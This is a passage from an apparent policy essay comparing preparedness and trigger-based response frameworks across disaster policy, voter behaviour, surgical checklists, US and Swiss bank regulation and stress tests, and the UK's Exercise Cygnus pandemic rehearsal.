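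Members of a commission of inquiry already know how events turned out. When NAIIC judged the causes of the Fukushima accident "all foreseeable", its members could not recover the view they would have taken in 2010, and there was no second commission, unaware of the tsunami, to compare them with. Their judgement may still be right, but the case for it has to rest mainly on what people wrote down beforehand. TEPCO's 2008 wave calculation is good evidence because it was recorded three years before the accident, and it is much stronger evidence than the commission's sense of how obvious the danger had been.

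Even old documents can mislead, because investigators search for warnings about the event that happened and rarely count equally alarming memos about events that didn't. Suppose a full search of a company's files found one accurate warning and forty-nine false ones that looked just as serious. If an inquiry reported only the accurate one, its readers couldn't apply the C/L rule, because they wouldn't know how many false alarms the company would have had to act on.

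### What voters have rewarded

Gailmard and Patty's model gave a reason why voters might punish prevention, and voting records can at least show whether they reward it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with county presidential votes in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They measured each county against its own results in other years and adjusted for national swings, so that a county that always floods or always votes Republican would not distort the findings.

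When relief spending in a county over the three years before an election was $10 a person instead of $1, the president's party did about 0.77 percentage points better there. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending, on things such as flood control and training for emergency staff, had no detectable effect on votes. The margins of error rule out an effect even a sixth as large as that of the same proportional increase in relief.

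Voters may be rewarding direct payments rather than disaster relief in general. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, as with compensation to farmers for lost crops, and not when it paid for clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would also reward direct payments for preparedness, because these made up only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending. They did find evidence against two other explanations. Voters did not respond more to spending in the last year before an election than to spending over three years, and they did not respond to the largest preparedness projects.

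Federal spending was consistent with politicians knowing this. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

### How a dollar of preparedness came to be worth fifteen

Healy and Malhotra's most quoted figure is that $1 of preparedness spending prevents about $15 of damage. To reach it, they first estimated how damage in a county changed after it received more preparedness money. This money tends to follow disasters, and a county that has just had a few very bad years will usually have better ones next, whatever anyone spends. They therefore controlled for earlier damage and relief spending. With these controls, 1 per cent more preparedness spending over two presidential terms was associated with 0.105 per cent less damage in the next term.

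They then turned the percentages into dollars. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per term, and preparedness spending averaged $670 million over the two terms before.

damage avoided = 0.01 × 0.105 × $47.0 billion ≈ $49.4 million

extra spending = 0.01 × $670 million = $6.7 million

saving per dollar = 49.4 / 6.7 ≈ $7.37

A levee lasts longer than one term, so later savings count too. Healy and Malhotra assumed that money earns 4 per cent a year and that preparedness loses 6 per cent of its value a year. Over four years these compound to factors of 1.17 and 1.26, so each term's saving is worth about 68 per cent of the one before. With the first term also discounted, the savings over all terms add up to about 2.1 times $7.37, or roughly $15.

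The $15 estimate is imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.105 runs from about 0.02 to 0.19, so by the same arithmetic a dollar could save anywhere from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra point out that if governments do the most urgent work first, the next dollar will save less than the last one did. On the other hand, the damage data cover only property and crops, so the estimate leaves out the value of lives saved. Other estimates are of a similar size. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) repeats a US Chamber of Commerce figure of $13, and the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* gives a range of $4 to $15. Even a saving of $3 per dollar would make a strong case for spending more, but the $15 figure is too uncertain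 to base a budget on.

### Whether voters are to blame

As Gilens and colleagues objected, Healy and Malhotra's data cannot quite support their conclusion that voters care about relief and not about prevention, because a vote reflects a preference only about things the voter has heard of. When Gilens and colleagues surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, 69 per cent said they would give prevention priority over relief and 20 per cent said the reverse. These preferences held up fairly well against opposing arguments. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first was 0.80 among respondents who had read only the arguments for it and 0.72 among those who had also read the arguments for relief. Support for putting relief first was 0.61 among those who had read only the arguments for relief and 0.55 among those who had read both sets. The risk of corruption and waste, which is central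 to Gailmard and Patty's model, was not among the reasons that respondents found most persuasive for preferring relief.

Survey answers commit respondents to nothing, and the sample was not random. Gilens and colleagues therefore also looked at ballot measures on disaster prevention, and found that these passed as often as other measures. This fits their explanation rather well, because a voter reading a ballot measure knows that the prevention project exists, but she may not know about a flood-control grant when she votes for president.

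Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, tested whether experience of disasters or information about prevention makes people more willing to pay for prevention. They asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. Respondents who had suffered from a disaster in the previous ten years allocated no more to preparedness than other respondents. The same was true when Bechtel and Mannino measured exposure by official records of damage and injuries in each respondent's county instead of self-reports. Patience had a larger effect than exposure, but still a small one, with the most patient respondents allocating about $2 million more to preparedness than the least patient.

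Information had a larger effect. Bechtel and Mannino randomly assigned some respondents to read that experts thought preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, from $100 billion to $7 billion. Those respondents allocated about $49.7 million to preparedness, compared with $44.4 million among those who had not read this. A 12 per cent increase from one paragraph is encouraging, but the paragraph described a saving of 93 per cent, and few real projects can be expected to save that much. Respondents also made their choice straight after reading it, and nobody knows how long the effect would last.

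The finding on exposure seems to conflict with what happened after Hurricane Katrina. In 2006 California voters approved $4.1 billion in flood-control bonds by 64 to 36 per cent, and supporters cited Katrina on the ballot. But concern can fade quickly. Late in 2006, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents ranked repairing the levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities. By the middle of 2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood protection as their chief concern. The two polls asked different questions, so the real decline was probably smaller. Still, a survey that asks about the past ten years would largely miss an effect that lasts only two years.

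A project can continue after the concern that started it fades and still finish too late. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees and planned to finish in 1978. Officials moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina hit. As a response framework, the levee programme had a planned action and some money, but no review that held anyone accountable for missed deadlines.

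Legislators may also misjudge the public. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) surveyed state legislators and members of the public. The public was as interested in preparedness as in relief. Legislators were open to spending more on preparedness, but said they responded less to attentive voters' views on preparedness than on relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, who describe the same research, legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, while the average respondent wanted the state to spend about six times as much as it did on each of relief and preparedness. Respondents had seen figures for their state's spending and past damage. Anderson and colleagues found that information about past losses, which are much harder to dispute than future ones, can raise support for preparedness without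 any forecast.

More recent work also suggests that people do not simply prefer relief. *Prevention or relief* (2026) reports an experiment in which Americans read about a fictional town under threat of flooding. They supported relief no more than prevention, and preferred prevention if the townspeople did not cooperate with government policies. Evidence from outside the United States is more mixed. Hartmann cites research on droughts in Brazil in which voters rewarded the president's party for spending on both prevention and relief, but more for relief.

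On balance, the voting records are good evidence that American presidents gained no votes from preparedness between 1988 and 2004, but poor evidence that the public did not want it. If the public did want it, the most likely reason presidents gained no votes is that voters did not know what anybody had spent. No study here tests that directly by telling real voters about a real project and then counting their votes. The closest evidence comes from Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in the participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways.

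Whether governments prepare does not depend on voters alone. Bussell (2025) argues in *Shocks and Politics* that governments prepare for natural hazards when the ruling elite is motivated and the state is capable.

### If-then plans

People who want to prepare and know how may still fail to act when the moment comes. Psychologists have tested a simple aid called an implementation intention, in which a person decides in advance that "if situation X arises, I will do Y", rather than only "I want to do Y". X and Y correspond to the trigger and the pre-planned action in a response framework.

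*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), by Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran, combined 94 independent tests and found that people with if-then plans were more likely to reach their goals. The average effect was 0.65 standard deviations, which means the average person with a plan did better than about 74 per cent of people without one. *The When and How of Planning* (2024), by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, covered 642 tests. The average effect ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations depending on the kind of outcome. At the low end, the average person with a plan did better than only about 61 per cent of people without one. Plans worked better when they had a true if-then form, when people rehearsed them and when people were already strongly motivated.

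The first two of those conditions support the ordinary advice to name the signal and the action precisely in an emergency plan, and then to practise. The third limits how far the findings apply. An if-then plan helps people do what they already want to do, such as exercise more or keep a medical appointment, but it does not give them a motive. It helps by sparing them from having to notice the right moment and decide again.

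### Checklists in a simulated operating room

*Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists* (2013) tested emergency checklists in conditions closer to a real disaster. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest or massive bleeding during an operation. For each team, they randomly chose which crises it would face with written checklists available and which it would face from memory alone. They counted how many essential steps the team missed in each crisis.

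Teams missed 23 per cent of the steps when they worked from memory and 6 per cent when they had the checklists. Every team did better with them. Because each team worked under both conditions, differences in skill between teams cannot account for the result. Ninety-seven per cent of the participants said they would want the checklists used if they were the patient in such a crisis.

Because the patients were simulated, the trial could show only that teams with checklists carry out more of the steps that doctors believe save lives, not that checklists save lives. The teams also knew when they had a checklist and might have tried harder with it. Finally, a checklist helps only people who have recognised what kind of emergency they are in. At Fukushima's Unit 1, operators who assumed that the isolation condenser was still running would have had no reason to turn to the page about its failure.

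### Cheap actions and expensive ones

The experiments on remedies are hard to apply to companies and governments because the people in them wanted to take the right action and could do so at almost no cost. In the C/L rule, C was close to zero. An anaesthetist who reads the next step from a card, for example, loses no income by doing so. These trials measured how well a written plan protects people against forgetting and confusion, but not whether people follow the plan when they have a reason to set it aside.

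Organisations often have such a reason, because when a trigger obliges a bank to stop paying dividends, or an AI developer to delay a release, somebody gains by arguing that the condition has not quite been met. In the experiments, the same person also made the plan and carried it out, as when someone plans to go running and then gets up early to do it. In a company, engineers may write the plan, an operator may see the signal, and a director who had no part in either may have to accept the loss. Even imaginary costs mattered in Bechtel and Mannino's survey, where support for a flood dam depended on its price although no respondent would ever pay for it.

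The operating-room trial is therefore relevant to the missing instructions on venting at Fukushima, because nobody there needed persuading that the pressure had to come down. It is hardly relevant to the sea wall.

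## What bank supervision records show about stress tests and triggers

Bank regulation shows how well people follow a plan when following it costs somebody money. Since 1991, US law has required regulators to act against a bank once its capital falls below fixed levels. Capital is roughly a bank's assets minus its debts, and it belongs to the owners and absorbs losses before depositors or the public do.

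### The 2008 crisis as a known danger

The hardest test of these rules came in 2008, and people still dispute whether anyone should have seen the crisis coming. Congress appointed the ten-member Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate, and it questioned more than 700 witnesses, according to HousingWire's *Commission finds financial crisis was avoidable*. In January 2011 a majority of six members concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. They listed warning signs such as the explosion in risky mortgages, the unsustainable rise in house prices and financial firms' growing short-term borrowing. They also found that regulators had powers they did not use. For example, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending but did not.

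Officials only partly understood the danger, though. They had debated whether there was a housing bubble, but the majority found that senior officials did not realise that its collapse could threaten the whole financial system. Nobody had a plan for containing a crisis, so officials improvised. They rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008, let Lehman Brothers fail in September and then rescued the insurer AIG, and the majority thought this inconsistency added to the panic. By the majority's account, 2008 was closer to a predictable surprise than to a gray rhino.

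The other four commissioners dissented. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*, objected that weak US regulation could not explain housing bubbles in Britain, Spain and Ireland, or the failure of large banks in European countries with stricter rules. They named ten causes, starting with cheap money from countries with large savings. Wallison (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, blamed US housing policy, which he said had produced 27 million subprime and other risky loans, half of all American mortgages. The majority disagreed, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) said in its press release that government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae had followed Wall Street into risky mortgages, not led it.

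Wallison also went too far in dismissing complaints about poor risk management as a "hindsight narrative" and doubting that any of the experts interviewed had been confident enough of a crisis to bet money on it. The commission interviewed Michael Burry and John Paulson, fund managers who had made fortunes by betting against subprime mortgages, although a bet that mortgages will fail is a narrower forecast than one that the banking system will collapse. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, had given a broader warning in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). He told central bankers that pay in finance rewarded taking hidden risks and that banks might stop lending to one another in a crisis. The record gives more support to the majority's claim that the danger was visible than to its claim that the crisis was avoidable. Given what happened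 in Europe, better American supervision might have made the crisis smaller without preventing it.

### Prompt corrective action

During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, US regulators let many failing lenders stay open while their losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which limits regulators' freedom to wait. It sorts banks into five categories by capital, and each step down brings stronger measures. Acting early matters because limited liability protects owners from losing more than they invested, so those with little capital left have good reason to gamble.

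The table shows two of the ratios in force in June 2026, from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital category definitions*, and the main consequences. The first ratio compares capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe bond. The second counts all assets equally. A bank drops a category if it fails any required ratio.

| Category | Total capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Core capital, % of all assets | What follows |
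|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10 or more | 5 or more | Ordinary supervision |
| Adequately capitalized | 8 or more | 4 or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Under 8 | Under 4 | A plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth; no new branches or businesses without approval |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Under 6 | Under 3 | The regulator must do at least one more thing, such as force a sale of shares, cap deposit interest rates or dismiss managers |
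| Critically undercapitalized | A separate test applies | Tangible equity of 2 or less | Regulators generally have to close the bank within 90 days |

The U.S. Code also prohibits a bank from paying any dividend that would leave it undercapitalized, and requires a parent company to guarantee the restoration plan up to 5 per cent of the bank's assets.

*Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how prompt corrective action had worked in the crisis. It covers 569 banks that fell into the bottom three categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and all of the failures cost the deposit insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first falling into those categories, with a median loss of 29.1 per cent. After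 adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action had reduced losses by 1 to 3 per cent of assets, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures may understate what the law achieved, because a trigger can work without being reached. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. A comparison among failed banks leaves out any bank that survived for that reason. The officials also said the 90-day limit gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which led to higher bids. But the law's stated purpose was to resolve failing banks at the least possible loss to the fund, and it did badly by that standard.

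### Why capital is a late signal

Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and $8 million in capital. Borrowers stop paying on $20 million of the loans, and the bank will eventually recover half of that. It has in effect lost $10 million, more than its capital, so it is insolvent. But its managers have a strong incentive to delay recognising the loss, and until they do, its reported capital stays near $8 million.

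The losses to the fund show how large this gap became. A bank that really had tangible equity of 2 per cent could repay its depositors in full. If the typical failure cost the fund 28 per cent of assets, the assets must have been worth far less than their book value, even allowing for losses from a hurried closure and sale. Many banks also lost capital too fast for the steps to follow in order. Nearly half of the failures came after two or fewer quarters below the threshold, and 40 per cent of the 270 skipped the first of the three lower categories.

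Other measures showed trouble earlier than the capital trigger. At the end of 2007, troubled loans made up 3.2 per cent of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, and 1.0 per cent at healthy banks. GAO built a statistical model to predict failure from capital, earnings, bad loans, liquid assets, unstable funding and the concentration of lending in a few sectors. As of early 2008, the model put the average chance of failing within a year at 3 per cent for healthy banks and about 20 per cent for banks that would fail without ever hitting the capital trigger.

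That does not settle where to put a better trigger, because under the C/L rule the threshold depends on the cost of intervening relative to the loss averted. If early intervention cost 1 per cent of a bank's assets and averted a loss of 28 per cent, regulators should step in once the chance of failure reached 3.6 per cent, barely above the average for healthy banks. They would then disrupt many sound banks. If intervention cost 5 per cent, the threshold would be 18 per cent, and regulators would miss many of the banks that went on to fail.

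Supervisors' existing monitoring identified most troubled banks before they failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, 82.5 per cent had been on a watch list within two years of failing, and the median time from listing to failure was 631 days. But listing a bank does not require anyone to act. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half received their first enforcement action 180 days or less before failing. Supervisors acted sooner after that, and the share fell to about 22 per cent.

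Any framework that ties action to one measure, as AI developers' capability thresholds do, depends on that measure moving before the harm does.

### The arithmetic of a stress test

A stress test tries to get round the delay by asking what capital would be after a specified disaster. Take a bank whose capital equals 10 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The test supposes a deep recession in which the bank loses 6 points on bad loans and investments but earns 2 points from its ordinary business:

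lowest capital = 10 − 6 + 2 = 6 per cent

The US minimum for common equity, the strictest kind of capital, is 4.5 per cent, so the bank survives with 1.5 points to spare. Since 2020 the Fed has also used the size of the fall to set each large bank's buffer, the capital it must hold above the minimum in ordinary times. The buffer is the fall plus a year of planned dividends, and never less than 2.5 points. If the dividends come to half a point:

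buffer = (10 − 6) + 0.5 = 4.5 points

required capital = 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 per cent

A bank that starts with 9 per cent, goes through the imagined recession and keeps paying its dividend ends up exactly at the minimum. The bank in the example has a point more than it needs. If it slips below 9 per cent, a fixed scale limits its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. At 8.5 per cent, for example, it could pay out no more than 60 per cent of its recent income. (The very largest banks face a further surcharge.)

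All of this depends on the scenario. If the Fed assumed losses of 8 points instead of 6, the same bank would fall to 4 per cent and fail, and its requirement would rise to 11 per cent. The test does not measure dangers that its designers left out.

### The 2009 test

The Fed and other regulators ran the first test of this kind in the middle of the crisis. It covered the 19 US bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, which together held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. On 7 May 2009, the regulators published their estimate that the 19 could lose about $600 billion over two years in the bad scenario. They required ten of the companies to raise another $75 billion in capital between them within six months, nearly half of it at Bank of America. The Treasury promised to supply any of that capital the companies could not raise from private investors.

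Nine of the ten met their targets without new government money, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, had to draw on the Treasury. Ben Bernanke, then the Fed's chairman, later called the test one of the turning points of the crisis. *The Information Value of the Stress Test* (2014), by Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino, used share prices to show that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would come up short, but not by how much. Shares fell more at banks whose shortfalls were worse than expected, so the test had given investors new information.

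It is harder to say how much the test calmed the markets, because share prices had been rising since early March and the Fed was buying bonds on a huge scale. The scenario was also milder than it sounded. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9 per cent in 2009, and the actual figure was 9.3 per cent. The Treasury's promise probably mattered a good deal, since regulators who have no money to offer are tempted to conclude that no bank needs it. In July 2010 European supervisors passed Ireland's two biggest banks, four months before the Irish government needed an international rescue. A year later they passed the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia, which needed rescuing that October.

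### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 without setting off any capital triggers. At the end of 2022, its parent company's common equity was 12 per cent of risk-weighted assets. The bank had put technology companies' deposits into long-dated, mostly government-backed bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The bonds it meant to hold to maturity were worth about $15.2 billion less than their book value, while its total equity was about $16.3 billion. Accounting rules let the bank leave this loss out of its capital. Risk weights did not reflect the loss either, because they mainly measure the chance that a borrower will default, and the US government was not expected to default.

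Supervisors had recorded many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it failed. The Fed's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (April 2023) counted 31 unresolved warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2021, examiners found basic faults in how the bank planned for withdrawals, but they kept rating its liquidity satisfactory. In the summer of 2022, they lowered its management rating and began work on an informal enforcement agreement, but had not delivered it when the bank failed about seven months later. The review found that supervisors had spent too long gathering evidence and building consensus.

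The bank also had its own trigger, an internal limit on interest-rate risk, which it had breached on and off since 2017. In 2022 its managers responded to a breach by changing the model's assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank. This lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds the bank held.

Silicon Valley Bank's depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and were set to withdraw about $100 billion more the next morning. Together, these withdrawals came to about 85 per cent of deposits, too fast a run for any supervisor to negotiate an agreement. Supervisors needed to act in the year and a half before. A stress test would probably not have forced action, because the bank had grown so fast that its first federal test was not due until 2024, and the main scenarios for 2022 and 2023 combined a recession with low interest rates.

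Regulators had a trigger that did not depend on capital. The Fed may move a bank down a category if the bank has failed to correct a poor rating for management, liquidity or certain other matters, and on paper the Fed could perhaps have done so here. But moving a well-capitalized bank down one category brings little more than limits on brokered deposits, which would not have addressed the problem.

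The Fed was judging its own staff, so its conclusions need some outside support. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) also found that the Fed had been slow to escalate.

### The plan that Switzerland set aside

Credit Suisse, a far larger bank, collapsed the same month. At the end of 2022 its common equity was about 14 per cent of risk-weighted assets, well above its requirement, but after years of scandals and losses its customers had withdrawn 138 billion francs of deposits in a single quarter. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, carried out 108 on-site inspections of the bank between 2018 and 2022, which led to 382 demands for correction, 113 of them on matters of high or critical risk. FINMA published these figures in its December 2023 report on the crisis, in which it asked for stronger powers, including the power to fine banks. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry mostly blamed the bank's managers but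 also criticised FINMA for relaxing the parent bank's capital requirements in 2017.

Unlike the American officials of 2008, the Swiss had a plan for the failure of Credit Suisse. FINMA would have taken control, wiped out the shareholders and turned about 57 billion francs of bonds into new capital, so that the bank could keep operating during a restructuring. The documents were ready on the weekend of 18 March, but the government chose to arrange a sale to UBS, the country's other big bank, for 3 billion francs, with a state guarantee against some of the losses.

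Officials feared, perhaps rightly, that carrying out the plan would set off a wider crisis, since nobody had ever tried it on a global bank. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, concluded in *2023 Bank Failures* (October 2023) that the plan had been a workable alternative, but also identified practical obstacles, including how US securities law would treat the converted bonds. Emergency funding was also a problem because Parliament had not yet passed a law allowing the state to guarantee emergency loans to a big bank, so the cabinet had to create the guarantee by decree within days.

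The sale also involved writing off about 16 billion francs of a different kind of bond, designed to absorb losses in an emergency. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off was unlawful, partly because the bank still met its capital requirements at the time. FINMA said it would appeal, so the authorities and the court still disagreed about whether the trigger had been met two and a half years after the write-off.

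### Buffers that banks would not use

Regulators intend banks to draw on their buffers in a crisis so that they can absorb losses and keep lending. The 2020 pandemic was the first big chance to see whether banks would do so, and they mostly avoided it.

*Un-used Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply Shocks at SMEs during the Pandemic* (2021), by José Berrospide, Arun Gupta and Matthew Seay, compares US banks whose capital was close to their regulatory buffers when the pandemic began with banks whose capital was well above them. The first group cut its loan commitments to small and medium-sized firms by 1.4 per cent more each quarter and was 4 per cent more likely to end an existing relationship with a borrower. *Caution: do not cross!* (2022), by Cyril Couaillier and colleagues, reports the same pattern in the euro area, where some firms could not find another lender and employed fewer people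 as a result.

Government support kept losses low in 2020, so few banks had to use their buffers to survive. That cannot explain why banks whose capital was close to the buffer threshold cut lending more than others did. Those banks wanted to stay above the threshold because a bank that enters its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses and may alarm its investors. The limits are meant to make banks hold the buffer in good times, but they also discourage banks from using it in bad times.

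One remedy is a capital buffer requirement that regulators can remove in a crisis. The Bank of England cut its requirement to zero in March 2020, which let banks use that capital without breaching their requirements. But regulators can release only a buffer they have already built up, and US regulators had set theirs at zero before the pandemic.

### US rule changes in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the Fed has been rewriting the stress tests, partly because banking associations sued it in December 2024 over the tests' secrecy. In April 2025 it proposed basing banks' capital buffers on the average of two years' results. If a bank's projected fall in its capital ratio grew from 4 to 6 percentage points, its buffer would rise by 1 point in the first year instead of 2. Averaging makes planning easier, but if the bank has become riskier, half of the increase comes a year late.

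In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models in full and to take comments on each year's scenario before using it. In February 2026 it decided to leave existing buffers unchanged until 2027 while it considered the comments on the models. The banks argue that a formula that sets how much capital they must hold works like a law, so they should be able to read it and point out its mistakes. Michael Barr, the Fed governor who had led the Silicon Valley Bank review, voted against the plan. He warned that banks would arrange their business to suit the published models and that the models would become hard to change.

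An earlier American test gives his worry some support. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published its full stress-test model as a formal rule. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen found in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015) that it then left the model's estimates unchanged for years while mortgages grew riskier, so the test showed the companies to be safe until shortly before they collapsed. But the Fed's tests may have been predictable despite their secrecy. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala found in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* that banks' projected losses in 2013 were almost perfectly correlated with those in 2014. Publishing the models but keeping the scenarios secret and varied might preserve more of the test's value than publishing both.

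Regulators are also loosening capital rules. In November 2025 they finalised a rule that eases the leverage requirement on the largest banks, which counts all assets equally. It lowers the capital that their banking subsidiaries must hold by more than $200 billion, although the parent companies' requirement falls by less than 2 per cent. Barr opposed this change too. Supporters argue that the old rule penalised banks for holding US government bonds and kept them from trading in that market when it most needed buyers, as in March 2020. Silicon Valley Bank complicates that argument, since it failed largely because of supposedly safe bonds. In March 2026 regulators also proposed new risk-based rules that would modestly reduce large banks' requirements, replacing a 2023 plan that would have raised them by about 16 per cent.

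The Fed took a similar approach to supervision in November 2025, when it published instructions telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork. Silicon Valley Bank's case offers evidence for and against this change. Examiners wrote up 31 problems at the bank and did not press the most important one, but the management faults they found were also among the earliest signs of trouble.

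### Scoring the record on the five parts

| Part | Prompt corrective action | Stress tests | The Credit Suisse plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Exact, but late | Forward-looking, but blind to anything outside the scenario | A judgement that the bank could not survive, which a court later disputed |
| Pre-planned action | Specific, and ends in closure | Limits on payouts, by formula | Detailed, and not used |
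| Owner | The bank's regulator | The Fed | FINMA on paper, the cabinet in practice |
| Resources | An insurance fund that was $21 billion in the red by the end of 2009 | Treasury money in 2009, and since then buffers that banks avoid using | Enough bonds to absorb losses, but no law for emergency loans |
| Review | Repeated audits with little effect on the triggers | New scenarios every year | Several inquiries after the collapse |

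Banking does best on pre-planned action. Regulators closed hundreds of small banks after 2008 under a procedure that everyone understood, and state officials who were told to close a local bank could point to a federal deadline when politicians objected. Responsibility for the decision was mostly clear too, but it was less clear for larger banks, because a decision that might disrupt the world economy did not stay with the agency named in the plan.

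The trigger is the weakest part, and reviewers have said so for decades. GAO pointed out in the 1990s that capital is a late sign of trouble, and in 2011 it recommended that regulators consider triggers based on other signs. The regulators generally agreed. In December 2011 a council of the main US financial regulators sent Congress a report on further steps to consider, according to CLMR's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Reports to Congress on Prompt Corrective Action* (2011). Regulators later raised some of the capital thresholds and added a measure of common equity. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, GAO asked Congress to require noncapital triggers. As of June 2026, the regulations still allowed supervisors to act on other signs of trouble but required them to act only on capital.

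## What pandemic exercises, inquiries and country comparisons show

Unlike bank regulators, who had to act when a number crossed a set threshold, governments preparing for a pandemic mostly had lists of lessons that no rule required anyone to act on. The danger was well known, since influenza had caused pandemics in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and the UK government put another one at the top of its national risk register. Governments rehearsed for a pandemic before Covid-19 and investigated their failures afterwards, and researchers can compare nearly 200 countries that faced the same virus.

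### Exercise Cygnus

The British government held Exercise Cygnus, a national rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, on 18–20 October 2016. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), more than 950 people took part, from government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and six prisons. The scenario began in the seventh week of a pandemic that could infect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths, with vaccine ordered but not yet delivered. Participants worked from their usual offices by telephone and email, and ministers attended simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

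The evaluators thought the command structure was sound but judged the country's plans and capability "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Some organisations arrived without plans, or with plans so new that nobody had trained to use them. Others relied on their staff's fading memories of the mild 2009 swine flu pandemic. The national strategy, written in 2011, referred to bodies that no longer existed. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could cope.

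Because the scenario began in week seven, nobody practised stopping the virus from spreading. A minister conceded in October 2020 that the exercise was not meant to cover this, or any disease other than influenza (Parallel Parliament, 2020). *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Hallett, 2024), found that no British exercise before 2020 had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. In February 2016 officials had held a smaller exercise on MERS, a coronavirus, which raised the question of quarantine, but nobody combined its findings with those of Cygnus to ask how to halt a new disease. Pandemic exercises, like bank stress tests, can test only for what their designers include.

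### What became of the 22 lessons

Cygnus produced 22 lessons. In February 2017 a committee of ministers, chaired by the prime minister, ordered a programme of work and agreed to consider more radical ways of controlling transmission, including keeping non-essential workers at home. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board took on the programme, but its work plan left out the more radical measures. The ministerial committee never met again. By August 2017 the official in charge of civil contingencies was warning that the Department of Health had not committed enough resources, and by April 2018 the deadline had slipped by a year. The board did not meet from November 2018 to November 2019, while officials worked on Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the European Union without a deal.

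In June 2020, officials recorded eight lessons as fully addressed, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published their tracker.

| Work following Cygnus | Status in June 2020 | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency legislation | Drafted | The draft became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020 |
| Research contracts held ready for a pandemic | Reviewed | Officials widened three of them to cover diseases other than influenza |
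| Surge and triage plans for hospitals | Complete | Officials had written two internal papers, and guidance for staff was still in preparation |
| Regular meetings of the four nations' health ministers | Complete | The ministers were already meeting about Covid-19 |
| Strategy for using antiviral drugs | Ongoing | A stockpile existed, and officials kept the plans under review |
| One overall operating plan for a pandemic | Not written | Officials had paused it for Operation Yellowhammer |

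The labels "complete" and "ongoing" were therefore an unreliable guide to whether something worked. The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* says that ministers accepted all 22 recommendations and that actions on every one "have been taken forward". This is compatible with the tracker, since officials can take an action forward for years without finishing it. Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that he had been reassured to learn of "a resourced structure to make it happen", but the board stopped meeting for a year a few months after he took office.

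Outsiders could not easily object because they had not seen the findings. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, through another organisation's legal action. Only eight of the 42 local emergency groups had taken part in the exercise.

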